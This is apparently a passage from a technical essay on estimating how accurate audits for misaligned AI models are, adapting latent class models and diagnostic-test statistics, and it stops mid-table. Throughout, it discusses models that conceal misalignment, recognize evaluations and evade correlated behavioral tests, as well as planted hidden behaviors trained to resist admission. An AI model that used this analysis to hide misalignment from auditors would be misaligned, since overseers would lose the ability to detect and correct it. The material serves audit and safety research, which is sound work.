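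The same arithmetic works on real data. Walter and Irwig analyzed the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists independently looked for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. All three reported it in 34 men, and none did in 1,513. The formulas give a prevalence of 5.4%, sensitivities of 76.5%, 64.4% and 74.9%, and false positive rates of 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0%. These match the estimates Walter and Irwig obtained numerically. The second radiologist appears less accurate on both measures, but Walter and Irwig caution that the first and third may instead have made the same mistakes, which would make them look better than they were.

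### The mirror-image solution

The value v = 0.16 fits a prevalence of 80% as well as 20%, and J₁² = 0.36 allows J₁ to be −0.60 as well as 0.60. The 80% prevalence goes with the negative J₁. If 80% of audited models are misaligned and the interpretability tool has a sensitivity of 0.10 and a false positive rate of 0.70, with the other tests reversed in the same way, all eight pattern totals stay the same. The two classes have swapped names, so every J changes sign. Zhang and Martinez (2025) state the general rule in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*: the prevalence becomes one minus its original value, and each test's sensitivity and false positive rate trade places.

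Both solutions have the same likelihood however many models the analyst tests, so only an assumption can exclude one of them. Pepe and Janes assume that a test's sensitivity is at least as high as its false positive rate. Misalignment can still be common under this assumption. If 80% of audited models were misaligned and all three tests were better than chance, the third central moment would be −0.020592 rather than 0.020592, and the analyst would see the difference in the totals.

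In the running example, the covariances are all positive, so the three values of J must have the same sign, and it is enough to assume that any one of the tests is better than chance. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, assume that more than half of the tests are better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies a latent class model to panels of AI judges, picks the solution that agrees better with the majority vote.

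The assumption is reasonable for most tests of AI models, but it could fail for models that conceal their misalignment. A misaligned model that suspects it is being tested may behave more carefully than an aligned model that doesn't, and a behavioral test would then flag it less often. If that happened with all three tests, the latent class model would label the aligned class "misaligned".

Zhang and Martinez observed a reversal of this kind in AI judgments. They asked seven AI models to decide whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, under three prompts and on two sets of questions, and compared the results with human labels. J was zero or negative in 7 of the 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, all on the harder questions with a prompt that left out the reference answer. They also fitted an extended latent class model that assumes a positive J. It ranked the answers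 worse than chance in exactly those seven combinations, with an average AUROC of 0.37, compared with 0.81 in the other 35. The ranking was also only slightly better than chance for one small AI model with a J of 0.09, which gave an AUROC of 0.56. Researchers could tell which class is which by including cases of known status.

### The expectation-maximization algorithm

The hand calculation applies to three tests with yes-or-no results. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a method that also handles more tests and results with more than two categories. It is the starting point for most later work on combining unreliable judgments, including those of AI models. It alternates between guessing the status of each case and estimating the error rates:

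1. Give every audited model a starting probability of being misaligned. A common choice is the majority vote: a probability of one if at least two of the three tests flag it, and zero otherwise.
2. Estimate the seven unknowns by counting, using the probabilities as fractional cases. The prevalence is the average probability. A test's sensitivity is the sum of the probabilities of the audited models it flags, divided by the sum for all audited models. Its false positive rate is the same calculation with the probabilities of being aligned. This is the maximization step.
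3. Recalculate each audited model's probability from its pattern of results, using the new prevalence and error rates. This is the expectation step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In the running example, 1,784 audited models are flagged by at least two tests, and the interpretability tool flags 1,442 of those, so the first estimate of its sensitivity is 0.81. The first set of estimates then gives a model that only red-teaming clears a 0.79 probability of misalignment, instead of the one used in the first count. A model that only the interpretability tool flags gets 0.08 instead of zero. Recounting with these probabilities lowers the tool's estimated sensitivity to 0.76, and another round lowers it to 0.74. After further rounds, the estimated sensitivity is 0.70 and the estimated prevalence of misalignment is 20%. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "a slow but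 sure way" to reach the maximum likelihood estimates.

An analyst who stops after the first count is treating the majority vote as the truth. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) shows that this is almost never exactly right, even if the tests err independently. Each voting pattern includes both aligned and misaligned cases, but the majority vote gives them all the same label. The resulting estimates always look plausible, so the analyst gets no warning that they are wrong.

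Jaffe and colleagues point out that Dawid and Skene's algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a local maximum, a set of estimates that small changes can't improve but a quite different set might. The result can therefore depend on the starting values, which also determine which of the two mirror-image solutions the algorithm reaches. If the analyst starts by treating the audited models that most tests clear as the misaligned ones, the algorithm will tend toward the reversed solution. Zhang, Chen and colleagues reduce this dependence by calculating initial estimates from the moments of the data, much as in the hand calculation, and then refining them with the algorithm. Jaffe and colleagues extend the covariance formulas to any number of yes-or-no tests.

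More categories also require much more data. In Dawid and Skene's original dataset, as described in R Documentation's *anesthesia*, five anesthetists assessed 45 patients before surgery, and one of the five assessed each patient three times. They used a four-point scale, which by Walter and Irwig's count requires estimating 60 error rates and three prevalences. Walter and Irwig expect estimates of 63 unknowns from 45 patients to be very unstable. An auditor with severity grades from a judge model may do better to reduce them to "flagged" or "cleared", though this loses some detail.

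### Combining the evidence on one audited model

The fitted latent class model also gives a probability of misalignment for each audited model, which statisticians call a posterior probability. It is the misaligned term in the pattern's equation divided by the pattern's total probability. The odds form of the calculation shows how much each test contributes. Before any testing, the odds of misalignment are 2,000 to 8,000, or 0.25. Each result multiplies them by a fixed factor:

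| Test | Factor if flagged | Factor if cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tool | 7.0 | 0.33 |
| Behavioral test | 12.0 | 0.42 |
| Red-teaming | 5.3 | 0.24 |

The factor for a flag is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. The factor for a clear result is the false negative rate divided by the specificity. The behavioral test has the lowest J, but its flags are the strongest evidence of misalignment because it rarely flags an aligned model. A clear result from red-teaming is the strongest evidence of alignment because red-teaming misses the fewest misaligned models among those audited.

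If all three tests flag an audited model, the odds that it is misaligned are 0.25 × 7.0 × 12.0 × 5.3, or about 112 to 1, which is a probability of 99%. If only the interpretability tool flags it, the odds are 0.25 × 7.0 × 0.42 × 0.24, or about 0.17, and the probability is 15%. If none of the tests flags it, the probability is 0.8%. The pattern totals match these figures. For example, of the 758 audited models that only the interpretability tool flags, 112 are misaligned, which is 15%.

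That 15% is lower than the 20% that applied before any testing because the two clear results outweigh the tool's flag. A 15% chance of misalignment may still justify a closer look at the audited model. The calculation treats the two clear results as separate pieces of evidence, so if one act of concealment can produce both, the true probability of misalignment is higher.

As with a single test, these probabilities fall as the prevalence falls. If only 2% of audited models were misaligned, a model with three flags would have a 90% probability of being misaligned, and one flagged only by the interpretability tool would have a 1.4% probability. An auditor who applies a fitted latent class model to a new group of AI models therefore has to estimate the prevalence again, even if the tests have not changed.

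Even if each cleared model is very unlikely to be misaligned, releasing many of them can release some that are misaligned. In the running example, if the auditor released every audited model that all three tests clear, 48 of the 5,862 released models would be misaligned.

### What the calculation assumes

All of these results rest on four assumptions about audited models and tests:

1. Every audited model belongs to one of two classes, and the classes correspond to misaligned and aligned.
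2. The tests err independently within each class.
3. Each test has the same error rates for every audited model in a class.
4. The tests are better than chance.

Walter and Irwig also require that every test be applied to every case and that errors on one case be unrelated to errors on another. The second condition is doubtful if an auditor counts many slightly different versions of one AI model as separate cases, because a test that misses one version will probably miss the others.

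The assumption of two classes would fail if misalignment came in degrees. *AGORA* (2026), which compares methods for combining AI judges' ratings, analyzes the same problem for answer quality. If quality is continuous, Dawid and Skene's method converges on the class model closest to the true distribution of ratings, so more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error. Even if two classes fit well, they might reflect a difference other than alignment, such as whether AI models are cautious or incautious. One of Pepe and Janes's objections is that the method estimates accuracy for a disease that nobody has defined.

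The assumption of constant error rates can be partly relaxed. Some misaligned audited models will be harder for the interpretability tool to catch than others, but the formulas still give the tool's correct average sensitivity if that difficulty is unrelated to how hard the models are for the behavioral test or red-teaming to catch. If the same audited models are hard for several tests, the tests' results will be correlated within the class, and conditional independence fails.

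The inference therefore depends heavily on conditional independence. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that Dawid and Skene's method cannot reach a single answer without it. An analyst with three tests can sometimes detect that the assumption has failed, because the formulas may return impossible results, such as a sensitivity above one or the square root of a negative number. Corrada-Emmanuel used such results to discard sets of three classifiers whose errors were too closely linked. The estimates from the remaining sets were sometimes within about 1% of the truth, although even slight links between errors remained hard to handle.

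The estimated rates can all fall between 0% and 100% even when the tests' errors are not independent. Pepe and Janes applied the method to three hearing tests on 666 people whose true status was known. The tests tended to err on the same people, and the method estimated the prevalence at 54% when it was 42%, and the first test's sensitivity at 84% when it was 66%.

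## Using two groups of models with different rates of misalignment

The analyst in the running example could not tell from an interpretability tool and a behavioral test alone whether 10%, 20% or 30% of the audited models were misaligned. Auditing a second group of models can answer this if the rate of misalignment differs between the groups and each test has the same accuracy in both groups. Hui and Walter (1980) developed this design for tests on patients in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*.

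### How a second group supplies the missing information

Two tests give three independent proportions for each group, so two groups give six. There are also six unknowns: the prevalence of misalignment in each group, and the sensitivity and false positive rate of each test. The numbers match only because each test's error rates are the same in both groups. If the error rates could differ between groups, there would be ten unknowns, five for each group.

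Suppose the auditor in the running example adds a second group of 10,000 models, half of them misaligned. The interpretability tool flags 4,000 of these, the behavioral test flags 3,250, and both flag 2,125. If the 10% solution for the first group were correct, the tool's 4,000 flags would mean that about a third of the second group was misaligned, and both tests would flag about 2,600 models. The 30% solution predicts that both would flag about 1,900, and the 20% solution predicts 2,125, which matches the auditor's count.

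The unknowns can be calculated by hand from the same covariances as in the three-test solution. Within a group, the covariance of the two tests is p × (1 − p) × J₁ × J₂. Between groups, a test's flag rate differs by d × J, where d is the difference in prevalence. Dividing a group's covariance by the product of the two tests' flag-rate differences cancels both values of J:

r = covariance ÷ (difference for test 1 × difference for test 2) = p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

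Write r_H for the group with the higher prevalence and r_L for the other. Then

d² = 1 ÷ [1 + 2 × (r_H + r_L) + (r_H − r_L)²]

p_H + p_L = 1 − (r_H − r_L) × d

In the example, the covariances are 0.0825 and 0.0528, and the flag rates differ by 0.18 for the tool and 0.165 for the behavioral test. This makes r_H 2.78 and r_L 1.78, so d is 0.30 and the prevalences add up to 0.70, which means they are 50% and 20%. The tool's J is 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.60, the correct value, and its error rates follow from its flag rates as before. A negative d fits equally well and gives the mirror-image solution, which Hui and Walter exclude by assuming that the standard test is better than chance.

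### Tuberculosis in a school district and a sanatorium

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. Both are positive if the arm has a large enough hard swelling after 48 hours. One group came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from a state sanatorium in Missouri.

| Group | Both positive | Mantoux only | Tine only | Neither | Total |
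|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 | 555 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 | 1,322 |

They estimated a prevalence of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. The error rates, with standard errors in brackets, were:

| Test | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mantoux | 0.034 (0.007) | 0.007 (0.004) |
| Tine | 0.031 (0.006) | 0.016 (0.006) |

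In an earlier study, 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by culture had taken both tests. The false negative rates in those patients were 0.030 for Mantoux and 0.033 for Tine, well within the margin of error of the estimates.

This is good evidence for the false negative rates in the sanatorium, but weak evidence for those in the school district. The estimated prevalences imply only about 15 cases in the school district, compared with nearly 950 in the sanatorium, so the estimated sensitivities would hardly have changed if the tests had missed a larger share of the milder cases at school. The check was also not fully independent, because the 362 patients came from the same study that supplied the sanatorium group, and it did not cover false positives.

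Hui and Walter consider independent errors reasonable when two tests have "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Both of their own tests depend on a skin reaction, so a patient whose skin does not react could test negative on both. If this had happened often, the estimated false negative rates would have been too low, but the comparison with culture shows no sign of that.

The example was also easy because the prevalences were so far apart. When Hui and Walter treated the Mantoux test as error-free, they obtained a Tine false positive rate of 0.017 from the school district and a false negative rate of 0.034 from the sanatorium. Their method is more useful when neither group is close to all healthy or all sick.

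### What the two groups must have in common

*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) uses simulations to test what happens when the design's assumptions fail. It finds that the estimates become less precise as the two groups' prevalences get closer together. If 20% of one group of AI models and 22% of another were misaligned, the interpretability tool's flag rates would differ by only 1.2 percentage points. With 500 models in each group, chance typically shifts that difference by about 2.6 points.

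Each test must also flag misaligned and aligned models at different rates. Otherwise its flag rate is the same in both groups, and the formulas divide by zero. This can easily happen with AI models. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried ten prompting attacks meant to make models reveal their hidden flaws. Five models with planted flaws and five clean controls admitted to flaws at indistinguishable rates.

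The assumption of equal accuracy is doubtful even in medicine. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analyzed 6,909 studies of diagnostic accuracy from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. The odds of detecting a sick patient were 1.47 times as high in the high-prevalence studies as in the low-prevalence ones, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy patient were 0.47 times as high. With those ratios, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at low prevalence would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity at high prevalence. One likely reason is that patients tend to be sicker where a disease is common, and advanced disease is easier to detect. Imperfect reference standards may also explain part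 of the pattern.

The tests must also still be conditionally independent. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* concludes that without conditional independence the error rates are not identifiable, even with more tests or more groups.

### Planted misalignment as the second group

An auditor rarely knows whether one set of ordinary AI models is misaligned more often than another, but could create a large difference in prevalence by using models with planted misalignment. One group could mix these models with clean ones, and the other could consist of ordinary models whose status is unknown.

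The auditor does not need to know how many of the planted flaws took hold, because the two-group method estimates their prevalence in the planted group. Kane and colleagues screened 13 Qwen models from AuditBench, the collection of models with planted flaws released by Sheshadri and colleagues. To pass, a model had to show its flaw in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only seven passed. The other six may still have had weak flaws, but an auditor who counted all 13 as certain positives could blame a test for missing behavior that was barely present.

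But this approach requires the tests to be as sensitive to natural misalignment as to planted misalignment. AuditBench shows that sensitivity can vary widely even among planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four versions for each behavior, 56 models in all. They taught the behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it. Then they trained the model not to admit to the behavior, either by rewarding answers that hid it or by using KTO, which also penalized answers that revealed it.

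An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited every model. It had 13 configurations, either ordinary chat alone or chat with one of twelve tools, and it repeated each audit 16 times. An audit succeeded if an AI judge decided that any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the planted behavior.

Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents and had not had KTO training, but in only 22.2% of audits of the hardest, which had learned it from conversations and then had KTO training. Tools that read or alter the audited model's activations raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3.8 percentage points on the hardest. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone on the hardest models, and none improved on it by more than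 2.1 points. A test's sensitivity in one of these groups would therefore be a poor guide to its sensitivity in another, even though the 14 behaviors were the same.

These success rates are not quite sensitivities, because the agent had to name the flaw rather than just flag the model. AuditBench also can't provide a specificity or a false positive rate, since all 56 models have a planted flaw. False alarms do occur, however. When the researchers altered a model's activations to make it more honest, it often reported misalignment it did not have, which led the agent to investigate problems that weren't there. To use AuditBench in a two-group design, an auditor would have to add unmodified models and ask the agent for a yes-or-no verdict on each model.

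Some of the variation in AuditBench may come from how strongly each model shows its flaw. But the models of Szablewski and colleagues showed each quirk about equally often, and activation oracles still identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly and only 16.3% of the time in models trained to imitate another model. The rate was 5.6% when the imitated model had learned the quirk through preference training.

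Planted flaws may be easier to detect than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of 33 planted-misalignment models with those of the models they were made from. The planted training left traces so strong that they obscured those of ordinary chat training, and the paper concludes that this strength is probably artificial. It recommends mixing in unrelated training data to weaken the traces. Szablewski and colleagues found this unreliable. In eight comparisons, mixing substantially lowered the activation oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

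Planting a flaw can also leave unintended defects that a test might detect instead. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their first KTO-trained models finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. They traced this to an error in the training data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

But planted flaws are not always easier to detect. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 small models that made decisions by a hidden rule, using a method that did less damage to their general abilities. They then tried to recover the rule with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The tool's results improved most for the models whose general abilities improved most. Crude training can therefore make a flaw either easier or harder to detect. The auditor may not know which sensitivity is higher,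 but has little reason to assume that they are equal.

### How unequal sensitivity distorts the estimates

An invented example shows how much this matters. Half of the models in a planted group are misaligned, compared with 10% of those in an ordinary group. The interpretability tool catches 90% of planted misalignment but only 50% of natural misalignment, and its specificity is 0.90 in both groups. The behavioral test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 in both groups, and the tests err independently. With 10,000 models in each group, the analyst sees these results:

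| Group | Both flag | Tool only | Behavioral test only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 3,650 | 1,350 | 850 | 4,150 |
| Ordinary | 490 | 910 | 1,210 | 7,390 |

The two-group method reproduces all eight numbers exactly, but four of its six estimates are wrong:

| Quantity | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in the planted group | 50% | 47.1% |
| Prevalence in the ordinary group | 10% | 4.7% |
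| Tool's sensitivity | 0.90 planted, 0.50 natural | 0.95 |
| Tool's false positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Behavioral test's sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Behavioral test's false positive rate | 10% | 13.9% |

The error comes from the misaligned models that the tool misses. In the ordinary group, the tool misses 500 of the 1,000 misaligned models, and the behavioral test flags 400 of those 500. The method assumes that the tool has the same sensitivity in both groups, and the planted group raises the estimate of that sensitivity. The method therefore counts most of the 400 flags as false positives. This raises the behavioral test's estimated false positive rate and lowers the estimated prevalence of natural misalignment by more than half.

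A higher false positive rate for the behavioral test also makes the method count some of the misaligned models that the tool missed in the planted group as aligned. This leaves some of the tool's real failures out of the calculation and raises its estimated sensitivity to 0.95, higher than its true value in either group. In the simulations in *Diagnosing diagnostic tests*, unequal sensitivity likewise biased the estimate toward the group with the higher prevalence, because most of the information about sensitivity comes from that group.

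The auditor would then trust the wrong test. Among ordinary models that only the behavioral test flags, 33% are misaligned, but the fitted latent class model gives each of them a 1.6% probability of being misaligned. It also implies that about 5 of the 7,390 ordinary models that pass both tests are misaligned, but the true number is 100. A smaller gap in sensitivity causes smaller errors of the same kind. If the tool caught 70% of natural misalignment instead of 50%, the estimated prevalence in the ordinary group would be 7.3%.

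### Checking for unequal accuracy

Two tests and two groups leave no free proportions for checking the fit, so the analyst in this example gets no warning. Hui and Walter point out that with three or more tests, researchers can let the error rates differ between groups. An auditor who added red-teaming as a third test could solve each group separately with the three-test formulas. If all three tests erred independently, the tool's sensitivity would come out as 0.90 in the planted group and 0.50 in the ordinary group, which would reveal the problem.

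A third group would also help, because two tests in three groups give nine free proportions for seven unknowns, which leaves two for checking the assumptions. If the third group consisted of ordinary models with a different rate of misalignment, no single sensitivity for the tool would fit all three groups. The check would miss a problem if the third group happened to fit the wrong estimates, and a poor fit would not show which assumption was wrong.

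Better still, an auditor could avoid planted flaws and instead divide ordinary models by something that affects how often misalignment arises but not what form it takes. Dividing them by how much of a particular kind of training they received might work, although more of that training could also make misalignment more severe and so easier to detect. Hui and Walter suggest dividing patients by sex or age, which could also affect how easily a disease is detected.

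In *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, Slote and Lee (2024) tried this kind of division on machine-learning classifiers whose true accuracy they could calculate. They used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with men and women as the two groups. They trained two classifiers on different columns of the data to make the classifiers' errors independent.

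The estimated prevalences were close: 8.4% of women and 31.6% of men, compared with true values of 11.0% and 30.5%. The estimated error rates were much worse:

| Classifier | True false positive rate | Estimate | True sensitivity | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5.8% | 0.8% | 45% | 61% |
| Random forest | 9.4% | 1.0% | 52% | 79% |

None of the 95% intervals for the error rates contained the true value. In a second trial, on breast tumors, the intervals for the error rates contained the true values, but the intervals for the two prevalences did not. The method estimated a prevalence of 82% in one group, where the true prevalence was 64%, and 3.5% in the other, where it was 12%.

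Slote and Lee suggest that better-trained classifiers, more specific prior assumptions or more iterations of the fitting procedure would improve the results. More iterations probably would not have corrected the census estimates, because the intervals were already narrow. It is more likely that one of the method's assumptions failed. The classifiers may have been more accurate for one sex than the other, or may have made the same mistakes despite using different columns. People with a high earner's education often have a high earner's occupation too, so both classifiers could wrongly predict a high income for the same person.

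## When tests share blind spots

Tests are conditionally dependent when, among cases with the same true status, one test's result helps predict another's. Shared errors, like those that may have affected Slote and Lee's classifiers, cause this dependence. The three-test and two-group methods both assume that tests are conditionally independent. Medical researchers often doubt this assumption, and auditors of AI models have at least as much reason to doubt it.

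### Why medical tests err together

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, describe two main reasons why tests may detect or miss the same patients. The first is that a severe infection is easier for every test to detect, so if one test catches a patient, the others probably will too. The second is that tests may share a mechanism. If several tests look for antibodies, they may all miss a patient whose body makes few of them. False positives can also be linked, because an uninfected person who carries some other parasite may react to several tests.

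Tests can also err in opposite directions. In children with tuberculosis, a high bacterial load makes culture, Xpert and microscopy more likely to be positive, but it may make the skin test less likely to be (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026, *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*). The skin test could therefore tend to catch the children the laboratory tests miss.

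The usual measure of dependence is the covariance of two tests within a class. Among cases with the condition,

covariance = share that both tests flag − (first sensitivity × second sensitivity)

The covariance between two tests' errors is zero if the tests err independently. Researchers often rescale it to a correlation, which is one if the tests err on exactly the same cases. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, calculated this correlation from two studies in which the true status was known. For two tests for toxoplasmosis in pigs, it was 0.33 among infected animals and 0.49 among uninfected ones. For two tests for an intestinal worm in refugees, it was 0.18 among infected people and 0.17 among uninfected ones, although one test looked for the worm in stool and the other was a blood test. Tests that work in different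 ways therefore don't necessarily err independently.

### Why tests of AI models may err together

An AI model that recognizes tests can pass both the behavioral test and red-teaming. It may recognize a test without saying so, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* was designed to examine this behavior. The model may also recognize only some tests. A fixed set of benchmark questions is probably easier to recognize than a long conversation that adapts to the model's answers.

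Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, note that an AI agent that writes evaluations might reveal a test's purpose to the audited model, for example by naming a file "scheming_test.py". They add that AI models can pick up on subtler clues that a human reviewer would not think to check. If the same agent prepared both the behavioral test and the red-teaming scenarios, it could leave the same clue in both.

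Tests can also share blind spots when the same language model judges both, for example by scoring the behavioral test's answers and the red-teaming transcripts. If the judge overlooks serious failures, as the smallest judge in Gautam and colleagues' audits often did, both tests could miss many of the same models. A judge that mistakes harmless behavior for misbehavior would instead make the tests more likely to raise false alarms together.

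An audit that uses interpretability tools can also depend on the model's behavior if the auditor chats with the model, as the investigator agent in AuditBench could. Concealment that defeats a behavioral test could then mislead the auditor too.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, mainly worry about how such evidence is combined into an overall safety assessment. They imagine ten research papers, each with some evidence that a new AI model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. The combined evidence is strong if the papers' uncertainties are independent. But it is much weaker if all ten assume the same theory of how AI models behave and that theory could be wrong, even if every paper is otherwise correct. Bowkis and colleagues attribute such correlations to AI agents that share training, human reviewers who share biases, and research that shares methods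 and assumptions. They do not measure how strong the correlations are, but the running example can show how much a moderate one matters.

### An example with partial concealment

Suppose that half of the 2,000 misaligned AI models in the running example partly conceal their misalignment and the other half are open about it. The tests' sensitivities are:

| Test | Open | Concealing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
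| Interpretability tool | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Behavioral test | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Red-teaming | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The averages, the specificities and the number of audited models that each test flags are the same as before. But the number of misaligned AI models that both the behavioral test and red-teaming flag rises from 960 to 1,065. The covariance of the two tests among misaligned AI models is 0.5325 − 0.48 = 0.0525. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.27, within the range that Schoneberg and colleagues found for medical tests.

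An analyst who assumes independence would apply the three-test formulas. The overall covariance between the behavioral test and red-teaming has risen from 0.0572 to 0.0677, and the third central moment from 0.0206 to 0.0256. The formulas then give:

| Quantity | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 17.4% |
| Interpretability tool's sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Interpretability tool's specificity | 0.90 | 0.88 |
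| Behavioral test's sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Behavioral test's specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Red-teaming's sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Red-teaming's specificity | 0.85 | 0.85 |

These estimates reproduce all eight pattern totals exactly, so the analyst gets no warning that four of them are wrong.

The errors arise because both behavioral methods miss many of the AI models that conceal their misalignment. The calculation in effect counts about 256 of the 2,000 misaligned models as aligned. The behavioral test and red-teaming miss most of these 256, so their estimated sensitivities rise when those misses are no longer counted. The interpretability tool correctly flags about 179 of the 256, but the calculation treats these detections as false alarms.

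The estimates for individual audited models are further off. Of the 832 models that only the interpretability tool flags, 22% are misaligned, but the fitted latent class model gives each a 5% probability of being misaligned. It also implies that about 17 of the 5,894 models that pass all three tests are misaligned, when the true number is about 80. An auditor who used these probabilities to decide which models to investigate would tend to ignore the tool when it had detected misalignment that the other tests missed.

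Shared false alarms cause the opposite errors. Suppose no model conceals anything, but one judge scores both behavioral methods and sometimes misreads harmless answers. Of the 400 aligned models that the behavioral test flags, red-teaming also flags 240, instead of the 60 expected if the errors were independent. The formulas again fit the data exactly, but they put the prevalence at 24.7% and the tool's sensitivity at 0.59 instead of 0.70. They also overestimate specificity, giving 0.98 instead of 0.95 for the behavioral test and 0.89 instead of 0.85 for red-teaming.

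An interpretability tool could also be best at detecting the AI models that the other tests miss, perhaps because concealment leaves traces in the activations. If its sensitivity were 0.50 for models that are open about their misalignment and 0.90 for those that conceal it, the average would still be 0.70, but the formulas would give 0.55. A latent class model that assumes independence can therefore underestimate a tool's sensitivity because the tool detects what the other tests miss.

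### When a latent class model overstates accuracy

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, extends a result that Uebersax published in 1988 and gives conditions under which the error is always in one direction. Spencer later published the argument as *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Diagnostic and Other Classifiers* (2012). It separates a case's true class from its latent class, which is whichever class the statistical model infers. The basic result has two conditions:

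1. Each test flags the latent positive class at least as often as the latent negative class.
2. Once the latent class is known, the true class says nothing more about the test results.

Under these conditions, a test's real false positive rate is a weighted average of the rates at which it flags the two latent classes. The latent class model's estimate is the lower of those two rates, so it can't be higher than the real one. For the same reason, the estimated false negative rate can't be higher than the real one either.

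The hearing tests that Pepe and Janes analyzed fit this pattern. The latent class model understated all six error rates. It estimated the first test's false positive rate at 12.9%, but the true rate was 40.1%. Spencer also describes a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three questions about whether they had ever received a poor or failing grade. University records showed that the first and third questions each missed about a quarter of the graduates who had received a D or an F, but the latent class model estimated that these questions missed only 2.1% and 1.2%. Many graduates who hid or forgot a bad grade on one question presumably did so on the others too, and an AI model that conceals misalignment across several tests would cause the same problem.

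The concealment example meets the first condition but not the second. Among the models that the calculation treats as aligned, the tool flags the misaligned ones much more often than the others, so a model's true status still helps predict the tool's results. The calculation therefore overstates the accuracy of the two tests that share a blind spot and understates the accuracy of the one that doesn't.

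### Adding dependence to the latent class model

Statisticians have three main ways to allow for shared errors. The most direct is to add a covariance, c, for a pair of tests in one class. For audited models that all three tests flag, the misaligned term p × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ becomes

p × Se₁ × (Se₂ × Se₃ + c)

The analyst adds the covariance, c, wherever the two tests agree and subtracts it wherever they disagree. c can't exceed the lower sensitivity minus the product of the two sensitivities, which is 0.60 − 0.48 = 0.12 in the example. The actual value, 0.0525, is 44% of that limit.

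A random-effects model, also called a latent trait model, gives each case an unobserved score, s, drawn from a normal distribution. The score can stand for the severity of an infection or how openly an AI model misbehaves. In one common version, a test's sensitivity for a particular case is

Φ(a + b × s)

where Φ converts any number into a probability, a sets the test's general sensitivity, and b determines how strongly the score affects it. If b is zero for every test, the errors are independent. Because the same score affects every test with a nonzero b, one random effect can link many tests at once.

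A log-linear model describes the logarithm of each pattern's expected frequency within a class as a sum of terms, one for each test that flags the case. A pair of tests can have an extra term, the logarithm of an odds ratio, which is added when both flag the case. In the concealment example, the odds that red-teaming flags a misaligned AI model are 3.9 times as high if the behavioral test has flagged it, so the term is about 1.4. Log-linear models never produce impossible probabilities and are fast to fit. On one simulated set of 2,000 cases, Okkaoglu and colleagues fitted a log-linear model in 1.3 seconds, a covariance model in 4.1 seconds, and a latent trait model in 51 minutes.

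All three methods add unknowns:

| Number of tests | Free proportions | Unknowns with independent errors | Unknowns with a random effect in both classes | Unknowns with a term for every pair in both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 17 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 25 | 43 |

The last column applies to both covariance and log-linear terms. By this count, either full version needs at least five tests, although having enough proportions does not guarantee a single solution. Analysts often reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that the random effect influences all tests equally, which adds only one unknown per class and brings the total for four tests to 11. They can also limit dependence to one class or to a few pairs of tests. Adding a single covariance or log-linear term gives ten unknowns with four tests. With three tests it gives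 eight, one more than the seven proportions available.

The table below applies this to the concealment example. All four rows reproduce the eight pattern totals exactly, and the interpretability tool's sensitivity is 0.70 in each.

| Covariance of behavioral test and red-teaming among misaligned AI models | Prevalence | Tool's specificity | Behavioral test's sensitivity | Red-teaming's sensitivity |
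|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4% | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
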